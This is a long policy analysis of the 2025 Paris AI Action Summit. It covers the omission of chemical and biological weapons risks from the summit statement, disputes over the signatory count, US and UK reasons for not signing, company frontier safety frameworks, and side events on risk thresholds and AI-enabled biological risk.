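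*Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a later French paper for the UN Secretary-General, describes the declaration's central pledge as a commitment by states not to authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-or-death decision while operating wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) adds that the declaration recalls commitments under humanitarian law. These commitments restrain governments and their officers, but they place no duty on chatbot developers and do not apply to a private person trying to make a nerve agent.

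The military declaration had modest support. Sofia Romansky, an analyst who spoke at the Military Talks, counted 26 mostly European signatories in HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*. The EU gave 27 two weeks later and the French paper gives 28, so a couple of governments probably joined late. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes three texts that governments considered in Paris: the main statement, one on fairness and workers' rights, and the military declaration. The United States and Britain signed none of them.

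French officials also discussed AI and chemical weapons in their paper for the UN, which made two points that the Paris statement left out. They suggested that AI could help inspectors by predicting unknown ways of synthesising chemical weapons, along with the ingredients, so that states could prevent their development. Elsewhere in the paper, they warned that non-state actors might use off-the-shelf civil technology to achieve tactical surprise. Together, the two points come close to the Seoul concern, because a system that can predict a new synthesis for an inspector could also do so for a poisoner.

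### How many signed

Reports of the number of signatories range from 58 to about a hundred, mostly because they count different things. The list that the French presidency attached to the statement on 11 February has 73 entries, but Estonia appears twice. Without the duplicate, there are 57 countries and 15 other bodies, including the UN, the OECD, a consumer organisation, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

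A corrected list, attached to the French version, adds Cambodia, removes a duplicate entry for Estonia, and drops every organisation except the European Union and the African Union Commission. The best count is therefore 58 countries and two unions, and the Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the statement lists the same 60 names. People who write that "60 countries" signed have usually counted the two unions as countries.

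Other totals are harder to reconcile. Reporters Without Borders gives 62 signatories, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries plus the two unions. Some of these totals may include late signatories, since Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the French presidency thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event. The figure of "around a hundred countries" in Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* is almost certainly the number of countries that took part, which the statement's opening line puts at over 100.

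### Reactions to the text

Experts began criticizing the statement the week before the summit, when Transformer published the leaked draft. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reports that critics found the draft vague and short on accountability. By the first morning, attendees were widely discussing it, RUSI's commentator recalled. Stuart Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and Andrea Miotti of Control AI thought it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies AI's effects on society, found the text "not strong enough" and regretted that it lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits.

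Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance organisation The Future Society, was less harsh. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", though he too wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

Hardly any of this criticism was about chemical or biological weapons. Miotti objected that the statement "says absolutely nothing" about superintelligent systems. An expert who spoke to Transformer anonymously wanted governments to prepare for artificial general intelligence within a few years. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, came closer to the unfinished work from Seoul. He dismissed the draft as "platitudes" and complained that it had nothing concrete on technical research or on "government testing of AI systems". His criticism is the most useful for judging what Paris dropped, because testing is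 how a government would find out whether a model could help someone misuse a pathogen, and the need for it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

A commentary on eTrade for all, a digital trade site, defends the change of direction. It argues that France deliberately lowered the summit's ambition, even calling the text a "statement" instead of a "declaration", and was right to turn from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones. The point about the name fails in French, where the text is titled *Déclaration*. The larger argument is reasonably convincing about superintelligence. But misuse of an existing chatbot isn't a long-term risk in the same sense, and Bengio's report already contained test results on biological weapons, though these were incomplete.

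A better defence would be that a short text for some sixty parties can't list every danger. Adding one leads to requests for others, and any government that dislikes a phrase can delay the whole text. This defence has some merit. China signed the Paris statement but had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so France might have lost an important signature by using the Seoul wording.

Still, the lists of signatories suggest that the obstacle was not very large. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 21 had signed the Seoul text nine months before, and another 22 belong to the European Union, which had signed it as a bloc. The other 15 had no earlier connection to the Seoul wording, but China, the most powerful of them, had accepted the milder language about biotechnology at Bletchley, which the drafters could have reused. Length does not seem to explain the omission either, since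 Seoul's ministers named the weapons in a sentence of about forty words, and the Paris statement covers linguistic diversity, intellectual property and an energy observatory.

France could also have covered chemical and biological weapons in a second document. Governments had three texts to sign in Seoul, and in Paris France got 26 governments to endorse a declaration on autonomous weapons without asking the other signatories of the main statement to agree. Governments that still wanted thresholds could have signed a short text on them without a consensus among all sixty signatories.

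## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States and the United Kingdom had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, but neither joined the sixty signatories in Paris. In his commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that these two countries had the strongest technical expertise on major AI security problems. The Paris statement left out chemical and biological weapons. Britain's explanation partly supports the idea that the two countries refused to sign as a joint protest at this omission, but most of the American evidence counts against it.

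### Britain's two reasons

On 11 February a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told reporters that discussions were continuing. Pineau and colleagues quoted the spokesperson as saying that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

The fullest version of the British explanation is in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a report in The Times. Starmer's official spokesman said the government agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

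Both complaints describe the text fairly. On governance, the signatories acknowledged the work of the UN, the OECD, the G7 and several other bodies without deciding which should do what. They wrote nothing about national security. The word "security" does not appear in the final statement, and "secure" appears only twice, both times in a list of desirable qualities.

No British or American official is on record as citing chemical or biological weapons as the reason for refusing to sign. The term "national security" can cover such weapons, but also cyberattacks, espionage and dependence on foreign technology. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, suggested that the British remark might be a veiled warning about China.

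When a reporter asked whether the government worried about upsetting France, the spokesman said no. He added that the government wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset" and would continue to support AISI, its testing body. Three days later, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, spoke in Munich and the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The timing fits the official explanation but doesn't prove what ministers were thinking on 11 February.

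Britain did sign other agreements in Paris. According to the technology news site eWeek, it signed one on cybersecurity and joined the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI, both separate from the three texts it declined. If Britain had dealt with cybersecurity in one document, the "harder questions" missing from another were perhaps about something else, and weapons are an obvious candidate. This inference is weak because the cybersecurity agreement may have been narrow, and the spokesman mentioned it only to show that Britain was still cooperating with its partners.

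Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". His remark only partly answers the spokesman, who had complained mainly about what was missing. Still, a government that agrees with most of a text but finds it incomplete can sign it and publish its reservations, much as Italy had done in the EU vote, so the gaps in the text don't fully explain why Britain declined to sign.

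### What Vance told the summit

The United States explained its decision even less. Pineau and colleagues reported that it did not immediately give a reason, so journalists looked for one in the speech that Vice-President JD Vance gave on the morning of 11 February. Hallam, for instance, quoted the speech to explain why the United States had declined to sign. But Vance never mentioned the statement, as the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) shows. The speech is good evidence of what the administration thought about AI, but only indirect evidence of why it did not sign.

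Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about opportunity, not "to talk about AI safety". He argued that countries would succeed in AI by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, since they might want protection from smaller competitors. Near the end he said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters", and he didn't say which concerns he would keep.

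He attacked two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. However, he did call for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American model.

Most of what he said about security concerned hostile states. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He warned other governments that buying cheap technology from such regimes would give those regimes access to their information infrastructure. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

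That last promise is broad enough to cover help with a chemical or biological weapon. But Vance was talking about keeping the technology away from rival powers, while the Seoul ministers had been worried about non-state actors. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a toxin might need only an ordinary account with an American company, not a stolen model or smuggled chips.

Vance named no chemical, biological or nuclear weapon in his fifteen-and-a-half-minute speech. The only weapon he described was a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held the day before. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but are "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in ...", then mentioned AI as another thing that people might consider dangerous. This comparison was the closest the speech came to addressing misuse, since it made the danger depend on who holds the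 weapon. Vance concluded from it that the great mistake would be for democracies to hold themselves back.

### The demands that The Times reported

The most specific evidence about the American position is secondhand. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had stipulated the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. Giulia Torchio, an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists the same objections in *The Paris Summit* (2025) but gives no source and may have relied on the same article. The later Times report, *UK and US snub France*, adds that Washington pushed to remove the words "inclusive and sustainable".

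The final statement does not mention existential risk, so the United States got what it reportedly wanted. It probably didn't have to push very hard, because the organisers had shown no wish to include the subject and the paragraph on trust and safety was settled by 30 January. Any American objection after that date would have been to a subject the draft already left out.

The organisers did not give way on the environment: sustainability stayed among the statement's priorities, and the energy observatory among its actions.

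The short text also kept its many references to the United Nations. Besides backing the UN scientific panel, the signatories acknowledged the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, and reaffirmed their commitment to a global dialogue on AI governance. The title still included "Inclusive and Sustainable", as in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February.

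The French made almost no visible concessions in the text. If the reports are accurate, the statement still contained nearly everything the delegation had asked the organisers to remove, which is enough to explain why the Americans refused to sign.

None of the reported demands was about chemical or biological weapons. Existential risk usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover, and most attacks with a toxin or nerve agent, though terrible, would fall far short of that. A government could therefore refuse to sign any text containing the words "existential risk" and still accept a sentence like the one from Seoul. The blogger Zvi nevertheless wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the American delegation had demanded the omissions critics were complaining about, those of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and of loss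 of control. The reported demand about existential risk could plausibly cover loss of control, but nothing in either Times report suggests that it covered CBRN.

It is also unlikely that anyone in the American delegation was pressing for the statement to mention chemical and biological weapons. *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*, published by Reuters the week before, cited three people with knowledge of the plans. The institute was the American counterpart of AISI, and its technical staff were the people most likely to raise the subject. The White House instead sent Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from its science and technology office. The statement was close to final by then, so the absence of institute staff is better evidence of American priorities than of why the statement was worded as it was.

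### Security, global rules and the American alliance

Dissatisfaction with the lack of security content is a reasonable explanation for Britain's decision not to sign. The government gave it as a reason, the text does lack that content, and Britain had started the summit series with misuse as one of its two main subjects. But no evidence has come to light of what British officials asked for. Evidence that they proposed a sentence on weapons or thresholds and France rejected it would nearly settle the question.

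The same explanation does not fit the United States well. Vance cared about national security, but he would have wanted a statement about stolen chips and Chinese infrastructure, which China would have been very unlikely to sign. The United States also began by asking the hosts to delete the reference to existential risk, which a government seeking stronger language on severe risks would not have done.

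Hostility to multilateral regulation and to the language of inclusion fits the American refusal much better. It is consistent with the reported demands and with nearly every page of the speech, including Vance's complaint that governments and companies had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". Supporters understood the speech the same way. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises it as a forceful rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation. The administration went further in February 2026, when the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as the American news site Common Dreams reported. The explanation is still an inference, though a good one, because no official gave it as the reason on the day.

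China may also have been a factor. Vance told the summit that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term", and China was about to sign. The United States had signed alongside China at Bletchley, but under President Biden.

Britain does not appear to have been rejecting global rules. Its spokesman complained that the statement was too vague about governance, an objection unlikely to come from a government that wanted less of it. Britain joined the sustainability coalition on the same day it refused to sign. The Times reports that Kyle had pledged on the Monday to go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies, and not to soften Britain's online safety rules to please Washington. In his speech, Vance criticised almost exactly this kind of policy.

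Britain may simply have followed the United States. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington", and the two were the only large Western economies that did not sign, both declining on the same day. Tim Flagg, chief executive of the trade body UKAI, told the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. His colleague Matt Warman, a former digital minister, thought Britain was right to do all it could to attract American investment.

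Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest," a spokesperson told the BBC. The denial alone is weak evidence, since any government would have issued one. Kyle's pledges and the sustainability coalition are stronger evidence, because they show Britain departing from the American position during the same two days on subjects that Washington cared about.

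Britain may have both sincerely objected to the statement and wanted to stay close to Washington. Refusing alone would have separated it from every major ally over a non-binding text that it mostly agreed with. Once the United States was staying out, refusing carried much less diplomatic risk, and signing would have meant siding with France and China against a new administration that was imposing tariffs. Most likely, British officials really did find the statement thin on security, and the American position made it easier to act on that view. It is impossible to know from the public evidence whether Britain would have signed if the United States had.

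### Approval and regret

People outside government connected the refusals most directly with chemical and biological weapons. When the draft leaked, Daniel Eth, who writes about AI risk and whose posts Zvi reproduces, argued that the United States should not sign a statement that "completely sidesteps" CBRN risks and loss of control in favour of diversity and inclusion. After the summit he wrote that he was proud of both countries for not signing.

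The AI analyst and forecaster Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, was also glad that neither country had signed. He complained that the statement ignored the risks from intentional misuse that France itself had recognised at Bletchley. He called the British spokesman's explanation "apt", and argued that governments needed tests, thresholds and response plans for AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological warfare. Ministers in Seoul had planned similar work, which the Paris summit dropped.

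Eth and Wildeford gave good reasons for refusing to sign, but these were not necessarily the governments' reasons. Zvi agreed with them about the text but, unlike them, distinguished between the two governments. He thought Britain had refused for the right reason and the United States for the wrong one.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that by not signing, the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. His statement, in Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), is mainly about AI-generated misinformation. He and Wildeford disagreed about British credibility largely because they had different risks in mind. The risk to information integrity was the only danger that the signatories had promised to keep addressing, so the text contained something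 worth signing for Full Fact but almost nothing for Wildeford.

Some academics liked the change in the statement that Eth and Wildeford disliked. In *The Paris AI Summit*, a commentary from Oxford's institute for AI ethics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the statement's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric focused on existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights and work, but they also did not discuss chemical or biological weapons.

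### The other absentees from Bletchley

Wildeford noticed that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines were also missing from the Paris list, and a comparison with the full Bletchley list, published by the news site Rappler, confirms this. Of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris, while these four, Britain and the United States did not. CSIS called the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the three summit declarations, and it did have the most signatories, but about a fifth of the Bletchley countries did not sign it.

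Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had "refused to sign". Some of them may have refused, but the list of signatories shows only that their names are absent. None of the four seems to have explained publicly why it did not sign, and a government can fail to sign for other reasons, such as its delegation lacking the authority.

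## Company safety frameworks and biological risk outside the main programme

To keep their promise from Seoul, the companies only had to publish safety frameworks by the time of the summit, which they could do on their own websites without a place on the French programme. Of the 20 companies that had signed by February 2025, 11 met the deadline, and ten of those 11 covered chemical or biological weapons in some form. Governments had planned to work on shared thresholds, but in the week of the summit that work amounted to a morning's discussion on a campus outside Paris and a meeting of biosecurity specialists.

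### Who met the deadline

The table below draws on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of what each signatory had published, and on METR's March 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks.

| Company | Framework published | Chemical or biological weapons covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes, under CBRN |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes, under CBRN |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, revised February 2025 | Yes, under CBRN |
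| Magic | 2024 | Biological only |
| Naver | 2024 | Yes, as an example of misuse |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes, both |
| G42 | February 2025 | Biological only |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes, under CBRN |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes, under CBRN |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Yes, under CBRN |
| Nvidia | After the summit, by March 2025 | Yes, under CBRN |
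| IBM | Summary of existing practices only | Not classified by METR |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI only | Not classified by METR |
| Mistral, Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax | None by the summit | None to assess |

It is unclear whether IBM and Samsung should count. METR left both off its list of published policies, but in March it described their documents as similar and written in response to Seoul. A generous count that includes both would be 13 out of 20.

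Companies published six of the 11 frameworks in the days before the summit, which is good evidence that the deadline prompted them to publish. Wildeford, who was scathing about most of the event, gave it credit for this, pointing out that every leading company investing billions in AI now had a voluntary commitment of some kind.

Besides publishing a framework, the companies had promised to set thresholds and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks from Naver and Cohere. Only six of the 11 companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development of a dangerous model. Amazon and Naver had them for deployment alone, Magic for development alone, and Cohere and xAI for neither.

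The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, graded the sixteen original signatories and announced on 19 February that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed on at least one part of the promise. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports the group's totals in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short. The six that complied fully can't be the same six that had both halting conditions, because Meta had both and the Midas Project still faulted it. The two outside groups read much the same documents but disagreed on what counted as keeping the promise.

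The frameworks also define biological danger in ways that are hard to compare. Anthropic set its lower threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Its testers compare what those people could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year. Meta looked for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Microsoft used a qualitative scale from low to critical, while xAI proposed to rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

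The same model, with the same test results, could cross one company's threshold and stay under another's. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to address this problem through shared thresholds, and the problem gave governments a good reason to compare the frameworks in Paris.

The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, shows how much freedom the commitments allowed. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure computer code. METR explained that the framework focuses on risks to Cohere's business customers, which is reasonable for a supplier of office software. The framework does not specify when a model's answers to chemistry questions would become dangerous, although a model that can summarise a firm's documents can often answer such questions.

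### Mistral's missing framework

Six signatories had nothing on METR's list. Two of them, the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, had less time than the others because they joined after Seoul. Inflection had joined at Seoul, and its co-founder had publicly looked forward to discussing its framework in France.

Of the missing frameworks, Mistral's was the most awkward for the hosts. The AI Action Summit's press kit lists Mistral among the world's "top champions" in AI and as a leading open-source project, but doesn't mention that the company had promised a safety framework for the summit. Wildeford wrote that the framework was "nowhere to be seen", and it troubled him more that nobody seemed to care. In his view, voluntary commitments work only if people are willing to shame companies into keeping them. The French government was best placed to apply that pressure, since the company's executives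 and most of the world's AI ministers were in the same city for two days.

The gap was more serious for biological risk because Mistral released models for anyone to download. A company that does this can't tighten access later, so it has to decide beforehand how much biological help would be too much, and a safety framework is where it would record that limit.

A public review of the Seoul promises would have shown that the host country's best-known AI company had missed the deadline. It would also have embarrassed guests from China and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates are home to the Technology Innovation Institute and to MGX, the largest investor named in the French announcements. The organisers therefore had a motive to avoid a review, but there is no evidence that they acted on it.

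### An hour at the Grand Palais

Several critics wrote that the summit did not follow up on the companies' promises. Wildeford thought work on improving them "wasn't present at all in Paris". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the programme had excluded companies' follow-up on the frameworks they had agreed to publish.

They were slightly wrong, because the programme did include a panel on the subject, from 10 to 11 am on 10 February. The panellists discussed what the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process had achieved, according to *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a notice by the think tank interface. The Hiroshima process is a G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The speakers were Lisa Soder, a researcher at interface; Takuo Imagawa, a Japanese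 vice-minister; Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere; Peter Sarlin, who ran the AI company AMD Silo AI; and John McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York. Audrey Plonk of the OECD moderated.

McDermid (2025), in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, wrote that the panel took place at the "summit proper" in the Grand Palais and reached no firm conclusions. He was encouraged that the panellists generally accepted developers could learn from engineers who already make software safe in other fields.

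Cohere was the only signatory on the panel, and its framework was the only one of the 11 that left out chemical and biological weapons. Nobody from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind was on the panel to explain how their company had chosen its biological threshold or what its tests had found. The panel had an hour for five speakers to cover two international initiatives and every kind of risk, so it could hardly have examined 11 frameworks even if those companies had taken part.

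This panel is the closest known event to the stock-taking that the organisers had promised in the press kit. But it discussed progress in general, and the organisers seem to have left no record of which companies had delivered. On 5 February, Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale committee that the summit would announce a foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI, but she did not mention a review of the companies.

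Wildeford also wanted governments to press companies for better tests, thresholds and response plans, and to say what outcomes they expected. Ministers could have done that in Paris without signing anything. Instead, METR and the Midas Project took stock of companies' progress, but neither had the authority to make a company disclose documents.

The panel's other subject had fared better. On 7 February, three days before the main programme opened, the OECD launched a framework at its headquarters for companies to report how they were applying the Hiroshima code. The OECD described it as the first global framework of its kind.

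### A morning on thresholds

The OECD and AISI held their discussion of thresholds the same morning at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris in Palaiseau, south of the city, as part of a scientific conference attached to the summit. The OECD's programme refers to the ambition in the Seoul ministers' statement and presents the session as a way to "facilitate greater international consensus" on how to assess risk.

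The summit organisers recognised the two-hour session, held on a Friday morning, as an official side event. Agnès Delaborde, who chaired the safety working group in the summit's trust track, also helped to introduce it. At least one person involved in the French preparations therefore knew that the Seoul work on thresholds was unfinished and thought it deserved a session.

Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI division, presented a survey of experts on thresholds. The first panel then discussed the experience of other industries. Its speakers included an official from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, an aerospace engineer, Jan Brauner of the EU's AI Office, and Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Nuclear and aviation regulators set limits in advance and require action when an operator reaches them, which makes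 the two fields a natural comparison. The comparison is less helpful for biological misuse, because engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from thousands of valves, but nobody has a comparable record of people trying to make a pathogen with a chatbot.

The second panel was about setting thresholds in practice. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technical officer, spoke alongside Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Maeve Ryan of Meta and Rumman Chowdhury, who led an organisation that tests AI systems. This group was much better suited to examining a safety framework than the one at the Grand Palais three days later, because a government tester could ask two developers to explain their thresholds, and the people answering had helped set them.

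The agenda listed no ministers or biosecurity organisations. The session was about thresholds for all kinds of risk, and the programme does not mention biology. The session does not seem to have produced an agreed threshold.

### The meeting on AI and biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and RAND jointly held a separate meeting on biological risk, which was also an official side event. NTI is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and RAND is a research organisation that has long advised the American government. Jaime Yassif of NTI and Sella Nevo of RAND chaired the meeting. NTI (2025) described the participants as policymakers and experts from AI safety institutes, organisations that develop AI models, and the biosecurity community, but did not publish their names.

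The subject was what NTI calls "AIxBio", the combination of AI and the life sciences, which covers chatbots as well as specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological material. Yassif acknowledged medical benefits such as faster vaccine development and argued for safeguards that would protect those benefits.

The organisers wanted a shared framework for understanding the thresholds at which AI would pose unacceptable biological risks, a research agenda on technical safeguards, and closer cooperation among the safety institutes. The first goal was nearly the same as the task ministers had set themselves in Seoul, except that it covered only biology and was assigned to experts.

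Participants did not announce any red lines, meaning capabilities that developers should not let a model reach without adequate protection. They stressed that technical experts needed to agree on these first and that somebody then had to build political support for them. Experts from the safety institutes saw value in a common research agenda and agreed that outside specialists could help with it. The group also discussed pursuing further work through an expanded international network of safety institutes, which governments had called for in Seoul, and through the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI had set up in 2024.

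Both channels were therefore older than the Paris summit. The meeting shows that specialists in government and industry were still working on biological misuse in February 2025 and trying to define the thresholds that the leaders' statement had dropped, but not that anyone had transferred the task to them. No government had asked NTI or RAND to draft thresholds on its behalf, and the participants' remark about political support suggests that they knew this.

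### Where Bengio's report went

The *International AI Safety Report* was the only work from the earlier summits that was both finished and officially backed by France, since a French minister had co-signed its foreword. Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, listed the report among the expected deliverables.

In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. Wildeford wrote that they pushed it into one of many side events, and the best-documented presentation fits his description. According to Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies* (2025), Bengio was to speak for ten minutes at an invitation-only event at 5:45 pm on 11 February, after that day's leaders' plenary. The French think tank was holding the event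 with Microsoft and the business association Impact AI. A panel with speakers from Microsoft, the OECD, Singapore and the non-profit Partnership on AI would then discuss what AI developers could learn from aviation, nuclear energy and genome editing.

McDermid, who had contributed to the report, heard Bengio present it that week to an audience that cared about it, and remembered a serious discussion. Bengio was most concerned about the pace of change, which had been significant even since his team finished writing. The conversation then moved to AI systems that act for themselves, the concentration of power in a few organisations, and cybersecurity. McDermid does not mention biological weapons. They may have come up, but they evidently did not stand out to a well-informed listener.

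Some people at the summit found the report, a review of the science by about a hundred experts, unwelcome or too long. The *AI Action Summit report* from AI for Good, a programme run by the ITU, calls the review "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". It also says a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The complaint about rules is puzzling, because the review made no policy recommendations. Campos and Touzet noticed banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and by that standard the review would have been an obvious choice for the main stage.

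### The hotel events

Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that participating organisations hurriedly arranged offsite presentations on emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. He doesn't name the companies, hotels or audiences, so it is unclear whether anyone discussed biological thresholds there or what the companies learned.

McDermid attended an "informal and wide-ranging" discussion that the Centre for the Governance of AI held at the Hôtel des Arts et Métiers, and left convinced that international cooperation on safety was needed. The OECD's list of events included AI Safety Connect, an invitation-only gathering on 9 February with planned panels on safety at the leading AI companies and on coordination among the safety institutes. McDermid also went to a dinner that the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, gave at a private club, where he met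 more current and former ministers than he had ever seen in one place. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, spoke there about investment in AI and the importance of safety and assurance.

Ministers attended side events, but they seem to have gone mostly to those with broad subjects and prominent guests. Officials and researchers attended the working meetings on thresholds. They could explain the problem to a minister afterwards but could not make the decision on the minister's behalf.

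### Whether the organisers "excised" risk

Ó hÉigeartaigh's strongest claim is that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". This is an exaggeration if applied to the whole week. The organisers gave official status to the threshold session and the biology meeting, one of their working-group chairs helped to open the threshold session, and the panel on voluntary commitments took place inside the Grand Palais. The OECD had also run a public consultation and an expert survey on thresholds beforehand, so the threshold session was not a last-minute addition. Ó hÉigeartaigh evidently meant the main venue, because he describes the discussions held elsewhere, but "excised" is still too strong for a programme that included a trust track and a panel on safety commitments.

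Official status should not count for much, though. The organisers recognised side events under the *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*, whose preamble describes the summit's purpose as building open, public AI infrastructure for social, economic, cultural, health and environmental benefit. CSIS counted around a hundred side events over about ten days, some run by the French government and others independent of it. Recognition shows that the French were willing to let biosecurity specialists meet in Paris under the summit's name, but it did not require them to make room for biosecurity in the programme or the statement.

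Ó hÉigeartaigh's word is much more accurate for chemical and biological weapons. No known session in the main programme was about these weapons, and the only panel on company promises included a single signatory, whose framework did not cover them. Ministers at Bletchley had discussed biosecurity in the first listed roundtable, but in Paris a minister had to go outside the summit to hear about it.

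### What a side event could do

Campos and Touzet were pessimistic about the main programme, but they thought the side events showed real progress over the past year in research on managing AI risks. Small meetings have some advantages for biology in particular. Without a livestream, specialists can speak more freely about what a dangerous answer from a model would look like, and officials who test models can compare methods with the companies that build them. If participants agree on a research agenda, laboratories can start on it without waiting for a communiqué.

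After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself came to favour handling safety and security risks in their own processes, close to technical and security experts. He argued that refocusing the next summit on these risks would muddle several issues that people understand better separately. He also expected a narrow focus on the most advanced models to appeal more to Washington than broad regulation. The NTI and RAND meeting was closer to the format he favoured than anything at the Grand Palais.

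Side events have no authority over governments. EU member states had finished approving the text of the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, and the threshold session began at ten the next morning, too late for any agreement among its speakers to change the text. Another official side event, Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025), was scheduled for 10:30 to 12:30 on 11 February, with AISI due to explain how safety institutes could inform policy. The most senior policymakers were in plenary at the Grand Palais that morning.

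A side event also has no power over companies. Google DeepMind and Meta chose to send staff to talk about thresholds, and Mistral, which had missed the deadline, was not on the programme. An international summit can at least make absence uncomfortable, since a company's home government attends and other governments can ask it for an explanation. The experts at the biology meeting could propose a red line but could not oblige a company to observe it or a minister to defend it. NTI said it would keep pressing for AI and biosecurity to have a place at future summits, and did not treat its meeting as a substitute for the main programme.

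## How British and American security bodies kept working on these weapons

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he listed chemical and biological weapons first among the subjects its scientists research, ahead of cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control.

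AISI had been testing models since its launch in November 2023, and by early 2024 its tests included biology. This work was well under way when Kyle gave it a new name and more publicity, though the dates alone make it look as if the subject left the summits and moved to a security body within a week.

### What changed with the name

Some of what Kyle announced was new. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Its first subjects included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". This instruction was useful against biological misuse because developers keep little control over open models.

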